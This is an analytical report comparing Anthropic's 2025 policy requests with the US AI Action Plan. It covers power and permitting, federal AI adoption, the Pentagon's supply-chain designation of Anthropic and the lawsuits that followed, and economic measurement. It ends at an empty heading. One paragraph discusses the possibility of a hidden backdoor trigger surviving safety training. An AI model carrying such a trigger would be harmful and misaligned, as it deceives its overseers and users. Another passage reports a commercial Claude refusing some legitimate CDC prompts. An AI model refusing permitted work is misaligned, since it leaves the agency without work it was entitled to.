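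The 2027 date was the weak part of the forecast. In its July report, Anthropic expected a training run to need two gigawatts in 2027 and not to need five until 2028. At two gigawatts per developer, the same calculation gives 16 to 20 gigawatts for 2027, less than half of what Anthropic had told the White House four months earlier. The July report forecast a need for at least 50 gigawatts by 2028, apparently including existing capacity. By February 2026, Anthropic expected the industry to need 50 gigawatts "over the next several years", according to TechBriefly (2026).

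The target was also hard to reconcile with construction times. Anthropic estimated that a gigawatt-scale data center could take up to two years to build, so one opening in 2028 would need its approvals by 2026. By the same reasoning, data centers opening in 2027 needed approvals in 2025, the year Anthropic asked the government to speed up permitting.

Anthropic's figure was roughly in line with other estimates. Anthropic cited a forecast by the research firm SemiAnalysis that AI computing equipment in the United States would need 56 gigawatts by 2028, not counting cooling. *Securing Full Stack U.S. Leadership in AI*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, estimates 40 to 90 gigawatts of new demand by 2030.

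### The five requests and the Plan

The text in AGORA covers permits in detail and the grid in much more general terms.

| Anthropic's position | Closest recommendation in the Plan | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| A national target of 50 additional gigawatts by 2027 (stated in the running text) | Nothing | Left out |
| Faster federal permits, with enforced timelines | Exemptions from environmental review; wider use of the FAST-41 fast track; looser environmental rules | Adopted |
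| Faster approval of transmission lines | FAST-41 for data center energy projects; upgrades to existing lines | Changed |
| Work with state and local governments on their permits | Nothing | Left out |
| Consider existing federal funds for energy projects | Nothing | Left out |
| Explore using federal land for data centers and power plants | Agencies identify suitable federal sites | Adopted |

The National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA) requires federal agencies to study a project's environmental effects before they approve or fund it, and these studies can take years. A "categorical exclusion" exempts a type of action that normally has no significant effect, and the Plan recommends new ones for data centers. FAST-41, named after a 2015 law, puts a project's permits on a public timetable and has the agencies coordinate their reviews, without changing the legal standards.

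The Plan also suggests exploring a nationwide permit under Section 404 of the Clean Water Act, which governs building in wetlands and streams. A nationwide permit approves a whole class of projects in advance. Under the Plan's version, developers would not have to notify the government before starting work.

The Plan's first priority for the grid is to get more out of what already exists. It recommends keeping old power plants open, using backup generators at times of peak demand, and upgrading lines to carry more electricity along the same routes. For new supply, it favors "dispatchable" sources, which operators can turn on when needed, such as nuclear and geothermal plants. Relying on existing lines is sensible for the next few years, since Anthropic's July report put the average time to complete a new transmission line at more than ten years. But better use of those lines can meet only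 part of the need if demand grows by tens of gigawatts.

Anthropic welcomed the permit measures on the day the Plan came out and repeated its warning that power shortages could push developers abroad. It did not mention that the Plan set no target. The White House could easily have set one, and without it, it is hard to say whether the permitting reform is enough.

### The July 2025 permitting order

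Trump put much of this into force the same day. The Trump administration's *Executive Order 14318* (2025) covers data centers that add more than 100 megawatts of demand for AI and the infrastructure they depend on, including transmission lines, gas pipelines, power plants and chip factories. Projects qualify if they involve at least $500 million of investment or 100 megawatts of new demand, if they protect national security, or if one of four cabinet secretaries picks them.

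For these projects, the order told agencies to find existing NEPA exclusions within ten days and work on new ones. It opened FAST-41 to more projects and had the Environmental Protection Agency ease rules on air, water and polluted land. It gave the Army 180 days to decide whether data centers needed their own nationwide water permit, and told wildlife agencies to assess ten years of ordinary construction work at once instead of project by project. The requests for faster permits and faster transmission approvals therefore count as carried out, though faster transmission approvals have less effect than they might seem to, because state regulators also have to approve most lines.

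The order went further than the Plan on funding by creating an initiative to support qualifying projects through loans, grants, tax incentives and agreements to buy their output. Federal aid worth less than half of a project's cost would normally not trigger a NEPA review. In November 2025 the Energy Department lent Constellation Energy $1 billion to help restart a Three Mile Island reactor whose output Microsoft has agreed to buy. Anthropic had only asked the government to consider using existing funds this way, so that request also counts as carried out.

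Trump's order also addressed Anthropic's request on federal land. The day after the order, the Energy Department named four sites for data centers and power plants: Idaho National Laboratory, Oak Ridge in Tennessee, Paducah in Kentucky and Savannah River in South Carolina. The idea predates Trump's order, which revoked a Biden order from January 2025 that had already started the leasing of federal sites for AI.

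### Connecting to the grid

Permits are only one source of delay. Anthropic's July report put the usual wait to connect a new power plant to the grid at four to six years. Large customers need a connection too, and the utility has to check whether its lines and power plants can supply them.

The Energy Secretary asked the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which regulates interstate transmission, to consider new rules for large electricity customers, and FERC promised to act by June 2026. FERC had already ordered PJM, the grid operator for 13 eastern and midwestern states and Washington, DC, to change its rules for data centers sited beside power plants. In that December 2025 order, FERC found the rules unreasonable, according to the law firm BCLP's *FERC Directs PJM to Facilitate Faster Integration of Large Electric Loads*.

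On 18 June 2026 FERC ordered the six regional grid operators it oversees to justify their rules for large customers within 60 days or propose better ones. It wanted faster studies, clear rules on who pays for new lines, and new kinds of service for customers who can cut their use when power is short. The orders did not themselves change any rules, as the law firm Foley noted in *FERC Issues Six Tailored “Show Cause” Orders to Accelerate Large Load Interconnection*. They also fell short of what the administration wanted, according to Sorg and Paullin's *Federal Regulators Tell Electric Grid Operators to Fix Their Rules* (2026).

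States still control the siting of power plants and the rates that households pay, which limits what FERC can do. In October it rejected most of a PJM plan to cut off large customers in a shortage if they had not brought matching new generation. FERC said the plan intruded on state powers and appeared discriminatory (Howland, 2026, *FERC rejects most of PJM’s large load interconnection plan*). On 16 November PJM proposed studying new power plants and new large customers together in a single one-year review (Howland, 2026, *Grid operators file closely watched large load interconnection reforms at FERC*). That would be much faster than four to six years, though any lines the study called for would still have to be built.

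Customers that can cut their power use at peak times could help sooner. Ostrovsky reports that the existing grid would have room for another 76 gigawatts if data centers gave up 0.25% of their annual use by partly shutting down at those times. This reduction is equivalent to shutting down completely for about 22 hours a year. The Plan also recommends looking into this approach. But idle chips are expensive, and training runs are awkward to interrupt.

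### What companies have built

Announcements of new data centers are a poor guide to what exists, and developers often apply for grid connections in several places but build in one. EconoTimes' *An Estimate Puts U.S. Data-Center Buildout at 35% of Announced Capacity* (2026) reports that estimate, and also that requests in Texas exceed five times the state's existing electricity supply. Patrizio's *Up to 50% of data center capacity slated for 2026*, published in July 2026, reports that up to half of the capacity due that year could be late. OpenAI's Stargate project had about 0.3 gigawatts operating in April 2026, against more than nine projected for 2029, according to Epoch AI's *AI energy use*.

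Epoch AI's November ranking, *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026), estimates how much power sites can already draw for their computing equipment. Amazon's site in New Carlisle, Indiana, which serves Anthropic, is the largest at about 1.04 gigawatts. Colossus 2, built by Elon Musk's xAI, has 0.95, and Stargate's site in Abilene, Texas, has 0.82. Cooling and other overheads add roughly 20% to 40% to these figures. The largest planned site, Microsoft's in Wisconsin, should reach about 2.3 gigawatts in 2028. No single site on the list comes close to the five gigawatts Anthropic expected by 2027, although companies can link several sites to train one model.

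The national total has to be estimated from worldwide figures. A Stanford report covered by Business Today (2026) put the power use of global AI data centers at about 29.6 gigawatts in late 2025, though such estimates usually count the maximum power the equipment can draw, so actual use is lower. Ostrovsky reports that data centers' power needs have roughly doubled every year, which would mean about 15 gigawatts at the end of 2024 and 60 at the end of 2026. If half to two-thirds of that 45-gigawatt increase is in the United States, American capacity has grown by roughly 22 to 30 gigawatts since shortly before Anthropic wrote its submission.

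One more doubling in 2027 would bring the increase to 50 gigawatts or more, but there may not be enough electricity to run it all. The EIA expects total US generation to rise by 286 terawatt-hours between 2024 and 2027, enough to run about 33 gigawatts nonstop if all of it went to AI. Anthropic's revised date of 2028 looks more realistic.

Most new power plants are not the kind the Plan prefers. By the EIA's figures, the country will have added about 60 gigawatts of solar and 17 of wind in 2025 and 2026. Solar panels typically produce about a quarter of their rated output over a year and wind turbines about a third, so these additions equal roughly 21 gigawatts of constant supply, which data centers share with all other users. Some companies have installed their own gas turbines to get power sooner, and xAI used them to get a 140-megawatt data center running in 122 days. Owners still plan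 to retire 13 gigawatts of coal plants by the end of 2027, despite the Plan's call to keep old plants open.

### Electricity bills, pollution and local opposition

The average household price of electricity rose from 16.5 cents per kilowatt-hour in 2024 to about 18.2 cents in 2026, according to the EIA. AI's share of that increase is less clear. Much of a grid's cost is fixed, so a large new customer can lower everyone else's bills if the grid has spare capacity. But if the utility has to build new lines and plants, other customers may pay for them.

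Ostrovsky cites evidence for both effects. Electricity prices in Virginia, Oregon and Iowa, which have many data centers, often rose less than the national average between 2020 and 2025. But wholesale prices in the mid-Atlantic and Midwest were 76% higher in early 2026 than a year before, and an independent market monitor attributed up to a quarter of that increase to data centers. Growth in demand during the earlier years may have used up the grid's spare capacity.

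Anthropic promised in February 2026 to cover the price increases that its data centers cause for consumers, and Microsoft had made a similar pledge in January. The cost of a new substation is easy to cover because it is billed directly. Anthropic also acknowledged that extra demand can raise market prices, and this part of the promise is much harder to keep because analysts disagree about how large the effect is. Binding rates are more dependable than pledges. Virginia regulators approved a rate class in November 2025 that makes large customers pay for at least 85% of the grid capacity they contract for, according to Quartz (2026). This limits the cost that other customers bear when a company reserves a gigawatt and uses only half of it.

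The environmental objection is strongest where companies generate their own power. Nitrogen dioxide, which can aggravate respiratory disease, spiked in Memphis neighborhoods near xAI's first Colossus data center after the company installed gas turbines, reportedly without pollution controls. The Plan calls for streamlining or reducing rules under the Clean Air Act, the main federal protection for people living near turbines. Its defenders can correctly reply that NEPA exclusions apply only to actions that normally do little harm, and that NEPA generally does not apply to a private project that needs no federal approval or money, but neither point addresses the Clean Air Act proposal.

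Local approval, like power, has become a constraint on new sites, according to Vincent's *CBRE* (2026), an article on the property firm's market report. Some states and towns have considered or passed moratoria, though construction starts were still rising in October, according to Industrial Info Resources' *U.S. Data Center Construction Starts Still Soaring*. Trump responded that companies would make "massive contributions to communities" and that opponents must want to end up "backwards and poor", as quoted in TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers* (2026). The federal government does not seem to have made any serious effort to work with states and towns on their permits, so that request counts as not carried out.

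In March 2025, Anthropic wanted the federal government to work with state and local governments. By July it was also recommending leases on military and Energy Department land, partly because they would avoid state and local zoning, and federal transmission partnerships that would avoid lengthy state reviews. These measures could save years on a few very large sites, but they would also take the decision away from the people who will live beside those sites, which is much of what opponents object to.

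## Federal purchase and use of AI

The federal government is a very large potential customer for AI, and Anthropic wanted agencies to buy and use much more of it. Few of Anthropic's other requests would bring the company revenue so directly. The Plan adopted two of the four supporting requests, changed the other two, and added a condition on political bias that Anthropic had not requested. Seven months later, Trump ordered every agency to stop using Anthropic's products after the company refused to let the military use Claude for everything the law allows.

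### An assistant for every employee

Anthropic's main request was that the administration "systematically identify every instance" in which federal employees process text, images, audio or video, and add suitable AI systems to that work. It expected this to give practically every government worker an AI assistant. It also thought the effort would help agencies quickly discover what was stopping them from using AI.

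Read literally, the proposal covers nearly every office job in the government, and a complete list of tasks would be out of date before anyone finished it. Agencies already publish yearly inventories of the AI they use. Anthropic wanted something like a list of the work where agencies could use AI but don't.

The four supporting requests were more practical. Anthropic wanted the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which directs how agencies buy and use technology, to work with Congress on funding and purchasing rules and to put substantial AI purchases in the president's budget. It asked agencies to work together to remove regulatory and procedural barriers. It wanted the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies to use their existing powers in full to develop and buy AI faster. It wanted civilian agencies to start with their largest programs, such as tax processing at the Internal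 Revenue Service, health care at the Department of Veterans Affairs and the backlogs at the Social Security Administration.

Anthropic also asked for a working group of the Defense Department and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence. The group would propose rules to speed up AI purchases to the council that maintains the Federal Acquisition Regulation, the main rulebook for government contracts.

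### The Plan's recommendations

The text of the Plan in AGORA has a section on AI in government generally and another on the Defense Department.

| Anthropic's position | Closest recommendation in the Plan | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| Find every task that involves text, images, audio or video and add AI to it (stated in the running text) | Access to frontier language models, with training, for all employees whose work could benefit | Changed |
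| OMB works with Congress on budgets and purchasing obstacles | A shared purchasing toolbox, run by the General Services Administration (GSA) with OMB | Changed |
| A cross-agency effort to remove regulatory and procedural barriers | OMB works with all agencies to revise or repeal rules and guidance that needlessly hinder AI | Adopted |
| Defense and intelligence agencies use their existing powers in full | The Defense Department lists its priority workflows and automates them | Changed |
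| Start with the largest civilian programs | Agencies that serve the public most heavily run pilots together and increase their use of AI | Adopted |
| A joint working group on acquisition rules (stated in the running text) | Nothing | Left out |

The rating for the main request is a close call. The Plan calls for a mandate that agencies give employees access to AI "to the maximum extent practicable", which would provide the assistant Anthropic described. But Anthropic also wanted to change the systems employees work with, and only the Defense Department would search its work for tasks to automate. A chatbot can help a benefits clerk write letters faster without speeding up the claims system.

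The Plan's approach is probably the better way to start, because employees with access to a model will find many uses for it without a central list. It is weaker for large programs that no single employee can redesign, and the pilots would have to make up for that.

The toolbox would let any agency choose among several models that already meet privacy and transparency laws, and see how other agencies use theirs. It addresses obstacles to purchasing but provides no money. For the military, the Plan also recommends a virtual testing ground for AI and autonomous systems, and agreements that give the Defense Department priority access to commercial computing power in a national emergency.

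### Anthropic's list of matches

On the day the Plan came out, Anthropic listed four of the Plan's proposals on federal adoption as "closely aligned" with its own recommendations. Two of Anthropic's four descriptions match the Plan's text.

| Anthropic's description of the Plan | What the Plan contains |
|---|---|
| OMB will address resource constraints, procurement limitations and programmatic obstacles | No such task. OMB gets deregulation, a supporting role in the toolbox, and the service pilots |
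| A request for information on regulations that impede AI, with OMB coordinating reform | Both, as separate recommendations. OSTP leads the request |
| Updated procurement standards that remove barriers to using AI | The only update to procurement guidelines adds the condition on ideological bias |
| More AI in defense and national security through public-private collaboration | Broadly correct, though the collaboration mostly concerns computing power in an emergency |

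The OMB item in Anthropic's statement is worded almost exactly like the company's submission, so Anthropic seems to have described its own request and attributed it to the Plan. The procurement item is less accurate, because the Plan's change to the guidelines gives agencies a new reason to reject a supplier. Anthropic may have meant the toolbox, which does make buying easier. The list omits the two closest matches, access for employees and the pilots in public services. Companies write such statements in a few hours, and this one is weak evidence of what the Plan adopted.

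### The condition on ideological bias

The Plan would limit federal contracts to developers whose language models are "objective and free from top-down ideological bias". Trump put this into effect the same day with Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*. The order requires models that agencies buy to answer factual questions truthfully and stay politically neutral, and it gives diversity, equity and inclusion as an example of a dogma they must not favor. Developers may not deliberately build partisan judgments into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can easily see them. A developer that breaks these terms and does not fix the problem must pay for the removal of its model. OMB issued detailed guidance in December 2025.

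The term "top-down" limits the condition to deliberate slant. Models also pick up slants from their training data. Amodei (2025) wrote in *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership* that no model from any company is fully balanced in every reply, and that developers never fully control what their models produce. A user who gets a slanted answer cannot tell whether anyone intended it. The order partly avoids this problem by letting developers show compliance through documents, such as a model's standing instructions and test results. This takes companies little effort and gives agencies something to check.

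The risk is that the officials who judge neutrality work for a president with strong views about which companies are "woke". By October 2025, some people were accusing Anthropic's models of unusual political bias. Amodei responded by citing a January 2025 study by the Manhattan Institute, a conservative think tank, which found an earlier Claude model less biased than most major competitors. He chose the evidence, but a conservative institute had no obvious reason to favor Anthropic. When the government acted against the company in 2026, it relied on laws against sabotage, not the bias order.

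### How much AI the agencies use

The best measurements of federal AI use predate the Plan. In a July 2025 audit of 11 agencies, the Government Accountability Office counted 571 uses of AI in 2023 and 1,110 in 2024. Uses of generative AI, the kind that includes Claude, rose from 32 to 282. These figures come from the agencies' own inventories, which leave out the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies. They show that adoption was growing quickly before Anthropic's recommendations or the Plan could have had an effect. They are a poor measure of how much work AI does, because a chatbot for 50,000 people and a tool for five people each count as one use.

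The government has since done much of what Anthropic wanted. OMB replaced Biden's rules on agencies' use and purchase of AI in April 2025, and OSTP published its request for information on obstructive regulations that September, so Anthropic's request on procedural barriers counts as carried out. Its request on purchasing obstacles and the budget counts as carried out only in part. In August 2025 GSA opened USAi, a platform where agencies can try models from several companies. This and a series of government-wide discounts removed many purchasing obstacles, but there is little public evidence of action on the budget.

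The government does not seem to have run a government-wide search for tasks or set up the joint working group on acquisition rules, so both requests count as not carried out. There is too little public evidence to rate the request on large civilian programs. Mistakes would do the most harm in those programs, since a wrong decision on a disability claim can leave someone without income. Anthropic's submission did not discuss appeals or errors in such cases, but OMB's April 2025 rules require testing and human oversight for uses that greatly affect people's rights or safety.

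### Anthropic's federal contracts

Anthropic benefited from federal adoption for about a year. Judge Rita Lin set out the undisputed facts of the relationship in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Defense and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. From March 2025, the Defense Department used Claude Gov, a set of models for national security work, through Anthropic's partners. The department gave Anthropic a top secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting.

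In July 2025 the Defense Department signed a two-year agreement with Anthropic worth up to $200 million. It was an "other transaction", a type of contract exempt from most ordinary purchasing rules, and OpenAI, Google and xAI got similar deals that summer. Anthropic's request that the military make full use of its existing powers therefore counts as carried out. In August Anthropic and GSA announced that all three branches of government could get Claude for $1.

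A price of $1 avoids the budget problem Anthropic had raised, at least until the offer ends and agencies that have come to depend on Claude must pay full price. OpenAI had made the same offer a few days earlier. The defense agreement brought Anthropic at most $100 million a year, less than 1.5% of the $7 billion in annual revenue that Amodei reported in October 2025. Anthropic had much more business to lose from private customers who also worked for the government.

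In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, which refused some of the agency's prompts. Anthropic worked with its partners and the government to fix this, and Lin found no sign that the agency was unhappy with the solution. But the government's lawyers brought up the refusals repeatedly, and they are a fair example of how a supplier's safeguards can hinder a public agency with a legitimate need.

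### The two limits on Claude

The Defense Department, which has called itself the Department of War since September 2025, began talks with Anthropic that fall about putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the department's AI platform. It told Anthropic to drop its usage restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of the restrictions but kept two, which barred using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

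Amodei argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons, where a mistake can kill people. He also argued that existing law did not anticipate the surveillance that AI makes possible. An agency might lawfully hold records on millions of people but have only a few hundred analysts to read them, while a model could read them all. He said the military, not private companies, makes military decisions, and offered to help the department move to another supplier.

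The department argued that elected officials and the law should decide how the armed forces fight, and that a supplier's terms should not impose limits beyond the law. In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the department to include "any lawful use" terms in all its AI contracts. Emil Michael, the undersecretary who led the talks, said Anthropic's leaders had proposed in December that the military call the company in real time for an exception to one of its limits. He also said an Anthropic executive had questioned the use of Claude in a military operation. Amodei later confirmed that the company had no objection to that use.

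Michael's point about the phone call is strong, since nobody wants an officer under attack to wait for a software company. It is less alarming because the limits existed only in the contract. Lin found that Anthropic had no technical means to enforce them and could not see what the military asked Claude, so an officer who ignored them in an emergency would have caused a contract dispute afterward. The department could also reasonably refuse to sign such terms, but its dispute with Anthropic became much bigger because it did more than refuse.

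### The supply chain designation

On 24 February 2026 Hegseth gave Amodei three days to accept the department's terms. He said that if Anthropic refused, the department would label it a supply chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to force it to provide Claude without the limits. The two threats are hard to reconcile, because the first treats a company as a danger to national security and the second treats it as essential.

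Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. The next afternoon Trump called Anthropic a "radical left, woke company" on social media and told every federal agency to stop using its technology immediately, but gave departments such as Defense six months to phase it out. About an hour later Hegseth announced the designation and said no military contractor could conduct "any commercial activity" with Anthropic. Hours later, OpenAI announced its own deal to supply AI to the Pentagon.

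Agencies began to comply the same day. GSA took Claude off USAi, and the Office of Personnel Management blocked access to it. The Treasury, the State Department and Homeland Security followed, and the nuclear weapons agency in the Energy Department sent Anthropic stop-work orders. Over a hundred business customers told Anthropic they were worried about being associated with it. The company estimated that the full restrictions would cut its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars.

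Hegseth signed the formal determination on 3 March. Michael had given the reasons in a four-page memo the day before. He warned that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude during a military operation, that the model might contain hidden biases or backdoors, and that the company had become "increasingly hostile" in the press. On 4 March, the day Anthropic received its notice, Michael emailed Amodei about new contract language and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

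### Two lawsuits under two laws

Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March because the department had used two laws. One, from 2010, protects national security systems against sabotage by "an adversary". The other, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, covers sabotage or manipulation by "any person", and challenges under it go straight to the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit.

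| | District court in California | D.C. Circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Law behind the designation | 2010 law (10 U.S.C. § 3252) | 2018 law (41 U.S.C. § 4713) |
| First ruling | 26 March 2026: blocked the designation and the orders to agencies | 8 April 2026: refused to suspend the designation |
| Main ruling | 27 August 2026: mostly for Anthropic | 25 September 2026: for the government, 2–1 |
| Next step | The government plans to appeal | On 13 October Anthropic asked the court to rehear the case |

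Lin ruled that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for its public criticism, and had denied the company a fair chance to respond beforehand. She also found that Anthropic did not meet the 2010 law's definition of a supply chain risk, and that Hegseth had no power to ban contractors from all business with the company. By then the department had dropped its claim that Anthropic could interfere with a deployed model, and argued instead that Anthropic might "poison" a future version.

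A hidden flaw of that kind is technically possible. Anthropic's researchers showed in 2024 that safety training can fail to remove a secret trigger from a model, so the department's tests of each new version might miss one. But this is true of every supplier's models, and the department conceded that Claude was no riskier than other models whose workings nobody can fully inspect. Its only remaining argument was that it could not trust Anthropic. Lin found this hard to believe because the department had pursued a contract with the company after declaring it a threat. Government agencies were also discussing work with Anthropic on its Mythos model.

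Anthropic won only part of its case. Lin rejected its argument that Trump's order exceeded his constitutional powers, and found that five agencies, including Commerce and Veterans Affairs, had taken no final action she could overturn. Her ruling did not require anyone to buy Claude. *US judge strikes down Pentagon blacklist of Anthropic as illegal retaliation* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the government planned to appeal.

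The D.C. Circuit was more deferential from the start. In its April order, it weighed a "relatively contained" financial risk to one company against having judges manage how the military gets AI during a war, according to Clearinghouse's case summary, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. In September the court upheld the designation, ABC News reported in *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026). Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that the department had "ample support" for treating Claude as a risk in its systems, whether the department or its contractors used it, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented.

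The best argument for a formal exclusion is that if the department only stopped buying from Anthropic, Claude could still reach the department's systems inside other companies' software. Contract terms could have prevented that too, without a label that Congress designed for saboteurs. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, written for the America First Policy Institute, Thayer (2026) agreed that judges should be able to review decisions made on national security grounds, but said Lin had underrated the uncertainty that arises when a critical AI supplier keeps control over lawful military uses. Thayer had filed a brief for the government in the D.C. Circuit.

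Most of the outside briefs there supported Anthropic. They came from civil liberties groups, former military leaders, and employees of OpenAI and Google acting for themselves. Dean Ball, the Plan's main drafter, signed one. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), from a technology trade association that also backed the company, warned that the ruling widens what counts as a supply chain risk and leaves contractors less certain. In its rehearing petition, Anthropic similarly argues that the majority gave the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors without any evidence of hostility or bad motive, as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026).

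That worry seems justified. Any AI company could in theory tamper with its next model, so if a dispute over contract terms is enough to make that possibility a security risk, the department can exclude any supplier that bargains hard. The opposing worry is also real, because judges know much less than the military about what could go wrong in a war, and people could die if a court guesses wrong.

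### Anthropic's position in December 2026

The rehearing petition was still undecided on 20 November, when Morse (2026) argued in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full court would probably take the case. Morse cited three major cases since 2018 in which the D.C. Circuit had reversed rulings that favored the executive branch. Three cases are weak evidence, and appeals courts grant few such petitions. The court does not seem to have ruled since.

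Relations with the rest of the administration have improved. News reports said the NSA and NASA began using Mythos in the spring, although the NSA is part of the department that had labeled Anthropic a risk. In early September, Commerce Secretary Lutnick signaled better relations, according to Reuters' *Anthropic Back in Trump’s Favour, Says US Commerce Chief* (2026). The D.C. Circuit ruled against Anthropic three weeks later.

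It is less clear how much defense work Anthropic has lost. Clearinghouse reports that the Defense Department canceled its contracts with the company after the designation. Government lawyers told Lin that Anthropic's federal contracts had not yet ended, and she attributed this to her March order. Unless a higher court changes one of the rulings, the Defense Department can keep Claude out of its systems, while civilian agencies are free to buy it. A contractor that sells software to both the Army and the Treasury could build Claude into the Treasury's version but would have to leave it out of the Army's.

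## Measuring AI's effects on jobs, growth and taxes

Anthropic's last five requests were for better information about the economy, which it expected AI to transform. The Plan included one of them in altered form and left out the other four. It told the statistical agencies to analyze data they already had and the Labor Department to set up a research hub. The hub does not seem to have published any findings yet. The Census Bureau has meanwhile asked businesses more detailed questions about AI. So far, nearly all the businesses that use AI report no change in how many people they employ.

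### The five requests

Three of the requests concerned surveys. In the American Time Use Survey, which the Census Bureau conducts for the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS), people report how they spent one day. It records someone who works with a chatbot for two hours of an eight-hour shift only as having worked eight hours. Anthropic wanted the survey to cover AI use at work and at home, including what kinds of tasks people used it for and which systems they used.

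Anthropic also wanted the Census Bureau to expand its Annual Business Survey, which goes to several hundred thousand companies. The companies would report which types of AI they used and for which tasks, with large language models counted separately. The survey would also collect data on the tasks workers perform in general, in a form compatible with O*NET, the Labor Department's catalog of what people do in more than 900 occupations.

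In its other two requests, Anthropic asked the White House to track how investment in computing power relates to economic performance, and to work with Congress and the agencies to examine how AI might change the tax base (the wages, profits and other things the government taxes).

The Annual Business Survey was an odd choice for a company that expected powerful AI in late 2026 or 2027, because its results come out slowly. In *Measuring the Economic Effects of AI*, a review for the Economic Innovation Group think tank, Goldschlag (2026) points out that the Census Bureau released answers about AI use in 2020–2022 only in fall 2024. With the same delay, answers about 2025 would come out in late 2027.

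### What task data would show about bookkeepers

Two hypothetical companies each have ten bookkeepers who work 40 hours a week. Company A uses AI to draft reminders about unpaid bills, while Company B uses it to enter invoices and match payments to bank statements.

| Hours per bookkeeper each week | Before AI | Company A | Company B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entering invoices | 14 | 14 | 3 |
| Matching payments to bank statements | 8 | 8 | 2 |
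| Chasing late payments | 8 | 5 | 8 |
| Answering managers' questions | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Preparing reports | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Total | 40 | 37 | 23 |

Company A uses AI to save 30 hours a week across its ten bookkeepers, which is less than one full-time job. Company B saves 170 hours, which is more than four. Both would answer yes if the Census Bureau asked whether they use AI, so their answers wouldn't show this difference.

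If the data used O*NET's categories, researchers could also look for other occupations whose workers spend many hours entering invoices, such as billing clerks, before those workers lose their jobs. But task data alone would not show whether Company B cut four jobs or took on more clients, so officials would also need its employment records.

### The Anthropic Economic Index

Anthropic had already begun collecting similar data. In February 2025, a month before the submission, it launched the Anthropic Economic Index, which uses an automated system to match conversations with Claude to O*NET tasks and totals them by occupation. According to Goldschlag, the first paper found that software development and writing accounted for about half of Claude's use. In 36% of occupations, people used it for at least a quarter of the tasks. The 36% is a share of occupations rather than workers, and a small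 share of an occupation's members could account for all of its conversations.

Anthropic acknowledged "inherent limitations" in the data. The most obvious is that Claude's users are not typical of American workers. OpenAI's similar study of ChatGPT found that writing was the most common use at work, and its results probably differ from Anthropic's partly because Claude is popular with programmers. Conversations also don't reveal users' jobs, so a student who wants help with a statistics assignment can look like a statistician. The Index has no data on wages, hours or layoffs. A company can also stop publishing its data at any time, including when the results become embarrassing.

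The data are still useful because they arrive quickly and show what people do with AI in more detail than a questionnaire could. Goldschlag wants AI companies to produce these data using one standard method, with help from the statistical agencies. Anthropic's requests would have helped with this.

### The Plan's recommendations

The text in AGORA has a section on workers that covers measurement and retraining together.

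| Anthropic's request | Closest recommendation in the Plan | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| AI questions in the American Time Use Survey | Nothing | Left out |
| More detailed AI questions in the Annual Business Survey | BLS, the Census Bureau and the Bureau of Economic Analysis study AI's effect on jobs with data they already collect | Changed |
| Task data compatible with O*NET | Nothing | Left out |
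| Track computing investment against growth | Nothing | Left out |
| Examine AI's effect on the tax base | Nothing | Left out |

The Plan's example of data the agencies "already collect" is the Census Bureau's Business Trends and Outlook Survey, which has a yes-or-no question on AI use. Analysts can compare the answers by industry or state, but they cannot learn which tasks the AI did unless the survey asks. Analyzing existing data is cheaper and quicker than running a new survey, and it places no burden on businesses.

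The Plan's closest recommendation to collecting task data is that NIST help measure how much AI raises productivity "at realistic tasks" in fields such as health care and agriculture. Such measurements could show how much AI can help a nurse with a task, but not how many nurses use it or how much of their day the task takes up.

In other ways the Plan went further than Anthropic's recommendations. It recommended an AI Workforce Research Hub at the Labor Department, which would publish regular analyses and plan for scenarios ranging from small to large effects on jobs. It also recommended using available funds to retrain people who lose their jobs to AI. Anthropic had put "preparing for major actions" in a heading but had not asked for retraining. When the Plan came out, Anthropic praised the retraining programs and offered its Index as a complement, but did not mention the missing survey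 questions or the tax study.

### Computing investment and the tax base

A simple comparison of computing investment with economic growth would mostly measure construction. Gross domestic product (GDP) adds up consumption, investment, government spending and exports, and subtracts imports. If a company spends $10 billion on a data center, including $6 billion on imported chips, investment rises by $10 billion and imports by $6 billion, so GDP rises by $4 billion. This increase comes during construction, whether or not the data center proves useful. Any gains from using the AI come later, in the output of the businesses that use it.

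A better version would also need figures on what businesses spend on AI. Goldschlag reports that the Census Bureau planned to ask about this in the 2025 edition of its Annual Integrated Economic Survey. By mid-2026 the bureau had published only the 2023 results.

The tax request matters because the federal government gets most of its revenue from taxes on people's income and wages. A single employee who earns $80,000 a year generates about $12,000 in payroll taxes, including the employer's half, and roughly $9,000 in federal income tax, for a total of $21,000. If the employer replaces this person with an AI system that costs $20,000 a year, its profit rises by about $66,000, and it pays about $14,000 more in tax at the 21% corporate rate. The government is then about $7,000 worse off, before it pays any unemployment benefits.

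If the employee finds another job at the same pay, the government collects the $21,000 again and keeps the extra corporate tax. If competition forces the employer to pass its savings on to customers, the extra corporate tax disappears. Payroll taxes fund Social Security and much of Medicare, so a shift from payroll to corporate taxes would leave those programs with less money even if total revenue held steady.

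Studying this does not require a new law, so the White House could easily have included it in the plan. The administration may have left it out because it doubts that AI will cause widespread job losses. It is unclear whether any agency has since taken up the request on taxes or the one on computing investment, so neither gets a second rating.

### The AI Workforce Hub

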